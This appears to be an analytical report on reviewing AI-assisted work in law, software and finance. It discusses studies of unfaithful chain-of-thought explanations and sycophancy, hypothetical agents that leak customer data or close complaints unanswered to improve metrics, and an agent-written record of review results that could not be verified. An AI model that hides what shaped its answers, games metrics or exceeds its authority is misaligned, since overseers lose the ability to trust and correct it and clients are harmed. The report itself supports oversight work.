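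Shared error therefore differs only in degree between human and AI work, but the difference is large. A firm's bad template harms only that firm's clients, whereas thousands of firms can use the same model, and a single firm may use it to draft, summarise and check. Banks come closest to covering this when they ask which of their models rely on the same data. The partner in the SRA's story could have found the error just by opening a lease, and reviewers of AI work can similarly compare it with a source that no model wrote.

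### Track records that do not carry over

The SRA accepts less checking of someone with "a long track record of doing similar work to a good standard". A solicitor who has advised well on fifty leases will probably advise well on the next one, but it is harder to tell which tasks are similar for a language model.

The GPT, Claude and Grok models in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were right 92% of the time on one collection of paired answers and 71% on the other, although they were given the same instruction to pick the better answer. Some of the drop may come from pairs whose right answer is debatable. But the five weaker models scored about the same on both collections, so a firm that chose a model by its score on the first would have greatly overestimated its advantage over the weaker models on the second. In Kohli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first of nine models on one set of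 sentence pairs and third on another, though the question was the same.

A run of good results is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Every program in Ron and colleagues' main experiment had first passed 200 tests without an error, but one then failed on about 1% of the million inputs. A program with that failure rate will pass 200 random tests about one time in eight.

A supplier may also replace the model version behind a product without changing the product's name or interface. Song requested particular models for the experiment but kept no record that could confirm which version had answered, and most offices probably know less about the versions they use. Even an unchanged model can give different outputs for identical inputs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

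One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed has stopped relying on authors' track records and now gives every change "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code". An author's good record is little reason to go easier on a change if the reviewer cannot tell whether the author wrote it, read it carefully or just passed it on.

Reviewing everyone's work as if an intern had written it is safe but slow. Suppose an intern's change takes 40 minutes to review and a trusted colleague's takes 10, and colleagues submit three-quarters of the changes. Reviewing every change as an intern's raises the average review from 17.5 minutes to 40, before counting any increase in the number of changes. It may also lead reviewers to look for the wrong faults. AI's mistakes often lack the other signs of inexperience that often accompany an inexperienced person's mistakes.

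Human track records are also unreliable, because people get tired, move into unfamiliar fields and rely on old reputations. AI's uneven performance across tasks therefore differs from human unreliability in degree. Changing the AI's version is closer to a difference in kind, as if the firm replaced an associate overnight with someone of the same name and the partner kept checking three cases in forty.

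A firm can, however, test a new version of an AI model on several hundred old matters in an afternoon, which it could never ask of a new associate. Banks already test models on past loans before using them. These tests suit a model working alone but are less useful for a person who works with AI, because her results depend on her own skill, the tool's accuracy and how carefully she reads its output on a given day.

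### Explanations that leave out the reason

When a partner doubts a passage in a draft, she asks the associate why it is there. If AI wrote the passage, the associate may not know, and the natural next step is to ask the AI, which will usually give a fluent reason. Many systems also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what led to the answer.

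To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

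Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. The rate was only 53.9% for hints that tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what a user seems to think. These rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

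The same sycophancy could occur in a law firm. Suppose an associate tells an AI system that the firm believes a client's claim is still within the time limit, and asks it to confirm this. The system agrees and cites two cases. When the partner asks why the claim is in time, she gets the cases but doesn't learn that the system might have reached the opposite conclusion if the associate had worded the question neutrally.

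What a reviewer learns also depends on whether she sees the model's reasoning or only its final answer. Using a simple keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. The count does not establish this, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a reviewer who reads only the answer, as many people do, is less likely to learn about the hint.

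*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same questions and models, shows how much this can vary between models from one developer. When a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, its reasoning and final answer diverged in 23.7% of cases for DeepSeek-R1 and 92.5% for the newer DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A reviewer who had found the older model's answers fairly candid would have been wrong to expect the same of the newer one.

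Researchers disagree about the value of such explanations. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) calls the evidence of unfaithful reasoning extensive, and says models trained to reason step by step are more faithful than others "but far from perfect". *From Plausible to Actionable* doubts that a model's account of itself reflects real introspection. It adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision, and that the explanation can vary between runs.

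*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defends models' explanations as useful for predicting their answers. In its experiments, other models tried to predict how a model would answer, with and without seeing its explanation. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is compatible with the results on hints, because an explanation can describe the considerations a model usually follows and still omit the one that decided a particular answer.

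People also give unreliable accounts of their reasons. A lawyer who cites a case because it was in last year's brief may sincerely say that it is the leading authority, and junior lawyers were telling partners what the partners wanted to hear long before AI. None of these studies tested lawyers or programmers with the same hints, so they do not show that models give less reliable accounts than people.

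Even so, an associate can remember choosing a case, and a model may have no comparable memory to draw on when it explains a choice. The partner can also check the associate's account against her notes and time records, and ask again next week to see whether it changes. If a model's explanation is only more text of the kind it produced the first time, the partner cannot investigate what happened by asking for it, and in that respect it differs in kind from the associate's account.

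A model may be unable to explain reliably why it wrote something, but this matters less than it might because a reviewer often needs to know whether a claim is justified, not how it came to be written. Whether a case supports an argument does not depend on why anyone cited it. Securities firms already record the source of every statistical table and chart in an advertisement, which lets a principal check the source without knowing what the writer was thinking. This approach fails for omissions, because a partner who wants to know why a draft ignores a line of cases has no source to check, and the model may invent an answer.

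### Work that nobody said was AI-written

A reviewer can allow for AI's weaknesses only if she knows AI was involved. At Pinsent Masons, the senior associate might well have looked up the insolvency rule if the junior solicitor had told her the quotation came from AI.

Developers told Newman and colleagues that when they don't know how far an author has used AI, they struggle to decide how much to review and how closely. Some can guess, and one could "clearly tell" that AI had written a change because it ignored the team's conventions. Such guesses work only when the code looks out of place, and they may not work for long. In the survey, 33% of developers said code that broke their conventions had become more common since AI arrived, and 34% said it had become less common.

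Authors in a hurry have a reason to let reviewers think that a person wrote AI-generated code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, about 52% of reviewers would accept a person's rewrite of working code without further explanation if the tests passed, but only 20% would accept an AI's. Authors may therefore break a disclosure rule most often when the extra scrutiny would be most inconvenient.

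Sometimes the worker does not realise there is anything to disclose. The false authorities in the Birmingham case came from a research function inside the firm's legal software, and the adviser in one of the Upper Tribunal's cases probably got his from Google's AI search. Either person might honestly have denied using an AI system if they thought that meant a chatbot.

Reviewers can also use AI without disclosing it. When Newman and colleagues asked how people used AI for review, 13% of respondents said they had it write comments, which they then posted by hand, unchanged. Unless the reviewer discloses this, the author will assume that a colleague has read the code. A team's records could then show ordinary peer review even though AI wrote both the code and the review, each submitted under a person's name.

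Undeclared help is much older than AI. Students and junior lawyers have long copied from old files, and people have signed work that others wrote. The solicitor Zubair Rasheed submitted grounds that his brother had drafted, and could not tell the tribunal exactly which other cases his brother had worked on. AI makes such help cheap, instant and available at any hour, so there is probably far more of it, but the reviewer faces the same problem.

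Help from AI can leave better evidence than help from a brother. Pinsent Masons could give the judge the junior solicitor's exchanges with its system. This works only when people use the firm's own tools. If an associate uses a chatbot on her own phone, the firm may have no record of it.

The existing practices that best handle undisclosed use of AI apply the same check whether or not AI was used. Neither the Upper Tribunal's statement of truth nor California's new duty to verify citations depends on anyone being honest about how a draft was written. Checking every citation this way is practical, but checking all of a long legal analysis or a large code change as though AI had written it would take far more work, so reviewers will keep trying to guess whether AI was used.

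### Agents that act before anyone reviews

Supervision, sign-off and peer review usually happen after the work is done but before it has consequences. An AI agent can open files, send messages and change records while it works, so some consequences may occur before the review.

A few of the agent risks that FINRA lists can appear in a finished report, where a principal has some chance of catching them. A general-purpose agent may lack the specialised knowledge a task needs, and it can still hallucinate or show bias.

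Most of the list concerns agents' conduct. They may act without a person's approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give. They may store, disclose or misuse sensitive information. They may also pursue outcomes that harm investors because their designers rewarded the wrong results during training.

Suppose a securities firm asks an AI agent to summarise a year of customer complaints, some in other languages. The agent sends the complaints, with names and account numbers, to an outside translation service. The summary is accurate and a principal approves it. She reviewed it properly, but the agent had already harmed customers by sharing their data, and nothing in the summary shows this.

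Suppose managers tell an agent to reduce the number of open complaints, and it closes the old ones without answering them. The monthly figures look excellent. Anyone who reviews the agent by its results would conclude that it deserves more freedom, because only the customers still waiting for a reply know that their complaints went unanswered.

To catch either problem, the firm needs a record of what the agent did, and letting an agent write that record is risky. Song ran 360 of the experiment's review sessions through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the coordinating session copied the results into files. A later audit of one run found 92% of the review findings word for word in the script that had created the files. The agent may have pasted real results into the script, but the original output no longer existed. Song could not confirm that the reviews were genuine, and so excluded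 the whole run.

Employees act outside their instructions too. The Washington paralegal who viewed privileged emails did the damage without writing anything a lawyer could have reviewed. Reading the firm's briefs would not have caught the office manager who overbilled clients. To prevent this, organisations restrict who can open a file, limit how much one person can spend and require two people to release a large payment, rather than relying on review of finished work.

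These controls come closer to covering agents than any form of review does. Much of what FINRA suggests is similar, such as monitoring which systems an agent can reach and how it handles data, tracking its actions and decisions, and restricting what it can do. The SRA tells junior staff not to work outside the tasks delegated to them, and says firms can build the division of tasks into their case management software. A firm could set the same limits for an agent.

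Transferring the controls is still not simple, because firms leave many of their limits on employees unstated. A firm does not need to tell a paralegal not to email a client's file to a stranger to save time. She would know it was wrong, and would probably stop and ask if she had any doubt. The firm cannot assume an agent will stop in the same place, so it has to work out in advance many limits it has never had to write down. An agent can also repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone looks at the log.

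An agent's harmful act may never appear in anything the reviewer reads, which makes this a new kind of problem for her. The people who decide what an agent can reach face a harder version of a familiar one. They already know how to keep a new employee out of the client account, and they would need to apply the same caution to software that works faster and is worse at recognizing what nobody would want it to do.

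## Building a review scheme from existing practices

An organisation can combine supervision, sign-off and peer review instead of using one of them for everything its AI systems produce. It can choose the review for each piece of work based on the nature of the task, which it knows before anyone starts. The author's seniority is a poor guide, and reviewers often cannot tell whether AI was involved.

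### Sorting tasks by harm and by the cost of checking

Organisations can sort most tasks by how bad an undetected error would be and how easily a reviewer could detect it before anybody relied on the work. These two factors give four combinations, each with its own treatment.

| | Errors are cheap to detect | Errors are costly to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | A named person approves each item | No use: people do the work |
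| Minor harm | A supervisor samples the items | The firm tests and approves the system |

Approving each item is ordinary sign-off, and it is practical for a firm when the check is quick. Sampling takes less work but does not protect a client whose item falls outside the sample. The supervisor can use the sample to estimate how often errors occur and change the process accordingly. Sampling is good enough only if the errors missed in the meantime are minor.

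If errors are minor but slow to find, reviewing even a weekly sample may not be worth the effort. The firm can instead test the system before adopting it, using cases whose answers it already knows, as banks do with their models. If an error would be serious and finding it would take about as long as doing the work, people should do the work themselves, because checking the AI's output properly would use up the time it saved. They could still ask an AI system afterwards to look for anything they missed.

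A rough calculation helps a firm decide whether to review borderline tasks. The average harm prevented by reading an item is the share of items with an error, times the share of errors the reviewer catches, times the cost of an error that escapes. In an invented example, 3% of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. If an escaped error costs a client £20,000, reading a draft prevents £480 of harm, so a £30 check is worthwhile. If it costs £100, reading prevents only £2.40 of harm, so a £5 check is not. This method is unsuitable when an error could lead to prison or deportation, and a firm should require approval of every item of that kind.

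Legal requirements can also be stricter than those in the table. FINRA's current rule requires a principal to approve even a harmless advertisement, and California lawyers will have to verify every citation they file.

One document may need more than one kind of review. In the partner's brief, checking that the forty cases exist is quick, but checking that they support the argument takes longer. If she has eight hours, she could cut the brief to the dozen cases it depends on, so that somebody has time to read them.

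A firm sorts items before anyone reviews them, so it may class a harmful item as minor, as might have happened with the faulty change to the email product. The firm can reduce this risk by sorting on plain facts, such as whether an item leaves the firm, mentions a deadline or involves client data, and by sending anything the list doesn't cover to a person for approval.

### One firm's leases, emails and code

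Suppose a law firm acts for commercial landlords and property investors. It has 30 lawyers, plus a few software developers who maintain its client website, and it wants to use AI for contract summaries, client emails and code changes.

If an AI summarizes a lease for a client and gives a clause number for every date and sum, a lawyer can check those details in minutes. But she can find an omission only by reading the lease, and a client who isn't told about a rent increase could lose a lot of money. The lawyer who approves it should therefore have read the lease, so the AI saves her only the work of writing the summary.

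Another client is buying a company with 2,000 leases and asks whether any of them lets the tenant leave early. The AI lists 60. The firm can easily check those 60, but it would have to read the other 1,940 to confirm that the AI missed none. It should not tell the buyer that there are no others based only on the AI's search. It could have people read the remaining leases, or it could report the 60, explain how often the system missed such clauses in tests, and let the buyer decide whether to pay for a full reading.

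A lawyer who sends an email drafted by AI should always read it first. For emails that arrange meetings, a second person needs to check only a sample. An email that gives advice, states a deadline or changes bank details needs a second person's approval if the sender is junior, and a change to bank details probably needs it whoever the sender is.

For changes to the website's wording, which are easy to see and reverse, the developers can rely on automated tests and reviewing a sample. A change to payments, or to who can open a client's files, needs approval from a developer who had no part in writing it. If a reviewer has spent several rounds instructing the AI agent, somebody else should approve the change.

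| Task | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Summary of one lease | Approval by a lawyer who has read it |
| Assurance that 1,940 leases contain no break clause | No use as the only basis |
| Subject labels for the firm's old files | Testing and approval of the system |
| Routine emails | Sampling, after the sender has read them |
| Emails about advice, deadlines or money | Approval of each |
| Changes to website wording | Automated tests and sampling |
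| Changes to payments or file access | Approval of each by an uninvolved developer |

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a supervisor checks *n* randomly chosen emails and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She can treat an error rate as ruled out if this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*, so she needs about 300 error-free emails to rule out an error rate of 1%.

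The table also gives the chance that a fault present in 5% of emails escapes the sample entirely.

| Emails checked | Upper bound on the error rate if all are clean | Chance of missing a 5% fault | Same chance if reviewers recognise the fault half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% | 47% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 1 in 5 million | About 1 in 2,000 |

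Ten emails are weak evidence, although a busy supervisor might naturally pull that many from one person's files. If the firm's 30 lawyers all use the same model, the firm can check ten emails from each and pool the 300 results. A fault that the model puts into 5% of everyone's emails should then appear about 15 times.

Someone has to combine the supervisors' findings. In this example, about 12 of the 30 individual samples would contain the fault, most of them only once. Separate supervisors could each correct one email, blame the lawyer and never learn that the model caused the fault. Pooled findings are also little help in assessing any one lawyer. A lawyer who sends AI drafts without reading them would account for only ten of the 300 emails, so his own supervisor still has to check his work.

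The arithmetic holds only if the firm picks the emails at random, including ones the lawyers would not have chosen to show anyone, and the process stays the same. If the supplier replaces the model in April, a clean sample from March is little help in judging later emails.

Above all, it assumes that reviewers recognise errors when they see them. If they recognise only half, ruling out a 1% error rate takes about 600 emails in which they find no errors. If the law on notice periods has changed and none of the reviewers knows, they will miss errors caused by the change, whether they check ten emails or 300.

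A firm can measure how well reviewers recognize errors by planting some in drafts before review. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Someone needs to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before the drafts go out. Reviewers who know about the exercise may read more carefully than usual, which would make the estimate too high but wouldn't harm clients.

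Sampling is also a poor way to show that serious errors are very rare. Ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand requires reviewing about 3,000 items without finding an error, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. Finding a single error among 300 items raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Where one error in a hundred is unacceptable, approving each item may be less work than gathering enough evidence to stop doing so.

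### What the author does before review

A reviewer gets more done if the author has already checked the work. The associate should read the AI's draft, correct it, and write a few lines on what she asked for, what she changed and what she is unsure about. She should not send the partner any paragraph she cannot explain.

Developers like this arrangement. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 635 developers named the strategies they found most helpful for code review. Self-review before submission was the most common choice, with 27% putting it in their top two, followed by giving reviewers more context on the author's intent, with 26%. The researchers warn that these ratings do not show that the strategies work. Reviewers also have an obvious reason to favour rules that give authors more to do. Still, the author is best placed to say what the work was supposed to achieve.

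The author should also disclose any use of AI. One developer told Newman and colleagues that he checks the logic of every condition when he knows a person wrote the code, and another said that disclosure made her question whether the change was needed. Others found it hard to say how much of a change AI had written, or did not find the disclosures useful. Only 10% ranked context on how the change was made, including AI use, among their two most helpful strategies.

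There is some evidence that people disclose AI use more when asked to. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Chen and others in which projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and fuller discussion during review. But those projects may have had more careful contributors to begin with.

Disclosing AI use doesn't in itself make the work more accurate. *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker on the EU's labelling guidelines for AI content, points out that a label shows how content was made but not whether it is true or who takes responsibility for it. "I used AI to find the cases and have read all but the last four" would help a partner much more than "AI-assisted". The fuller disclosure would also penalise honest authors less, because it credits them for their checking.

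Attached sources make errors easier to find, which can move a task from the right-hand column of the sorting table to the left. Every date in a lease summary should cite its clause, and every quotation its page. The reviewer still has to open the source and read the text around the cited passage, and attached sources don't help the reviewer find omissions.

### Limits on volume and on what agents can do

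Supervisors' workloads should depend on how much work their staff produce, not how many staff they have. Suppose ten juniors each write 20 documents a week and their supervisor reads a quarter of them, at 12 minutes each. That takes her ten hours a week. If AI triples the juniors' output, reading a quarter takes 30 hours, though she still has ten staff. If she has only ten hours, she can read just one document in 12.

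The firm can add supervisors, cap the output, or show by testing that one in 12 is enough. The SRA already expects firms to provide enough supervision for high-risk work, however much of it they take on. Researchers have measured how much more work reviewers now face, but not the volume at which reviewers start to miss more errors. Until that is known, a firm has to find its own limit, for example by planting the same number of errors in busy and quiet weeks and comparing how many reviewers catch.

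Permissions matter most for AI agents, because they limit the damage an agent can do even if nobody notices its mistake. The landlords' firm might let an agent read the leases for one matter and save drafts, but give it no way to send email, move money or delete files. A person would approve each of those steps, and anything else the firm could not undo.

A reviewer who receives too many approval requests would start approving them without checking them properly. The firm could hold actions that are only partly reversible for an hour so that a person can cancel them, but this helps only if someone checks the actions during that hour. Meta does something similar with code.

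The firm should keep a log of the model version, the instructions, the files the agent opened, its actions, and who approved them. Software outside the agent should write this log. The log should also record what reviewers corrected, because without that the firm cannot pool its findings or trace other work with the same fault.

The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Six months is short for legal work, where an error in a lease may surface years later. But the logs will be full of confidential information, which the firm has to protect for as long as it keeps them.

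### Independence earned one task at a time

Hospitals have long given trainees independence gradually, one task at a time. A junior doctor may insert a drip alone but still need a senior colleague beside her for a more difficult procedure. Medical educators call these tasks entrustable professional activities. For each one, supervisors decide whether the trainee may only watch, act with a supervisor in the room, act with a supervisor on call, or act alone. They base the decision on how well she performs that task, so skill at inserting drips doesn't qualify her to perform surgery.

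This suits AI better than judging a system trustworthy in general. The landlords' firm might let a model sort incoming emails without review, have it draft replies for a person to approve, and forbid it to calculate notice periods.

Meta has built something close to this for code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which changes can go live without a human reviewer. One of Meta's AI tools writes changes from "runbooks", which are standing instructions for one type of job, such as removing code that the program no longer uses. Each runbook has its own record. To qualify, a runbook must have caused no production incident (a failure in a live service) in the past 60 days, and people must rarely have rejected or reversed its changes. It must also have produced enough changes to judge it by.

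Some changes from a qualifying runbook still need human review. A separate model estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident. A change can skip human review only if it ranks in the safest half, or in the safest fifth if the runbook has no established safety record. An AI reviewer then reads the code and sends anything doubtful to a person. Daily caps range from 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook, and Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. Code covered by the US law on financial reporting always goes to human reviewers.

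When a fixed script makes the changes without generative AI, Meta can approve the script once and skip the AI review of each change. When a language model writes the changes, each one must pass the checks because the model's output varies. The landlords' firm could likewise approve a mail-merge once but check every AI-written letter.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. However, RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they would presumably have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. The researchers, who all list Meta as their affiliation, say that the comparison does not establish cause. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change "by over 330%", which is impossible because a time cannot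 fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

Even so, the results suggest that a large company can identify many changes that are unlikely to cause an incident. To learn whether human review would have added anything, Meta could have people review a random few per cent of the qualifying changes and count the faults they find. A law firm that stops reviewing routine emails should do the same, or it will have no way of noticing if the emails get worse.

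AI systems differ from trainees in two ways. A junior doctor usually knows when to call for help, but a firm has to test whether its AI system does, by including cases that the system should refer to a person. A doctor also stays competent from one week to the next, whereas the model behind an AI system may change. Meta's eligibility criteria for runbooks do not mention a change of model, so a clean 60-day record could apparently carry over to a new version with different faults.

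A firm should therefore give the AI less independence whenever the model changes. It could go back to approving each item, rerun its tests on old cases, and loosen its review again once the results are good. If the supplier does not announce changes, the firm can run the same 20 questions every week and investigate when the answers shift. Testing could get expensive if a supplier updates its model every month and each round takes several days. It may be worth paying for a contract that guarantees notice or lets the firm stay on one version for a year.

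### Whether AI needs rules of its own

A scheme like this is voluntary unless a rule requires it. People who want AI output checked disagree about whether professionals' existing duties are enough, whether AI needs its own oversight rules, or whether regulators should treat it as a product and test it.

The main argument for relying on existing duties is that they already apply, whatever tool produced the work, and require almost nothing from legislators. The drawback is that firms have to guess how much checking is enough, and some clients are harmed in the cases that settle the question. Nobody has measured how many AI errors these duties prevent.

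The EU has written separate oversight rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or safely stop the system. For some systems that identify people from their bodies or faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

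Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Under the European Commission text, financial firms can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them under EU financial law.

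None of this applies yet. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts start on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The landlords' lease summaries are probably not on the high-risk list anyway.

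These articles give overseers powers that professional duties often leave unstated, especially the authority to say no. An associate with the right to override the AI and enough support to exercise that right would be in a better position than one who only has to sign. But neither article specifies how much work one person may oversee or what share of errors she should catch. "Support" arguably includes enough time, though the text does not state this. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors.

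Compliance could easily become paperwork. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to empirical studies of whether oversight works, which take far more resources. An experiment is needed to show whether anyone presses a stop button in time, because a checklist can confirm only that the button exists. The duties have not begun to apply, so nobody can yet measure what they achieve.

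People who would assure AI like a product want most of the checking done before a professional sees the output. Developers would test each system for a stated use, independent auditors would examine the results, and somebody would keep collecting reports of failures. This is the only one of the three approaches that checks directly for errors that thousands of firms share. One good test of how a model reads leases could save each of those firms from having to find the same fault itself.

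Independent audit is also the approach that goes out of date fastest, because an audit covers one version of a model on one set of tasks, and the next version may need another. Auditors need access that suppliers may not want to give, and an auditor paid by the supplier has a reason to be lenient. Audits might also lead small suppliers to leave the market. A firm's own leases may be older or more unusual than those in the test, so a certificate would reduce the firm's testing without replacing it. RADAR's results are encouraging about testing and monitoring, but they are not evidence for independent audit, because Meta built, ran and reported on the system itself. There is no good evidence yet that audited AI systems lead to fewer errors in professional work.

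The three approaches can coexist, and the EU's AI Act already combines human oversight with product-style standards and assessments. The most useful single requirement a regulator could add to existing duties would be for firms doing high-risk work to plant errors in AI drafts and report how many their reviewers catch. This would take a firm some hours each quarter. It would apply to lease summaries as well as credit scores, and it would begin to provide the evidence that all three approaches lack.
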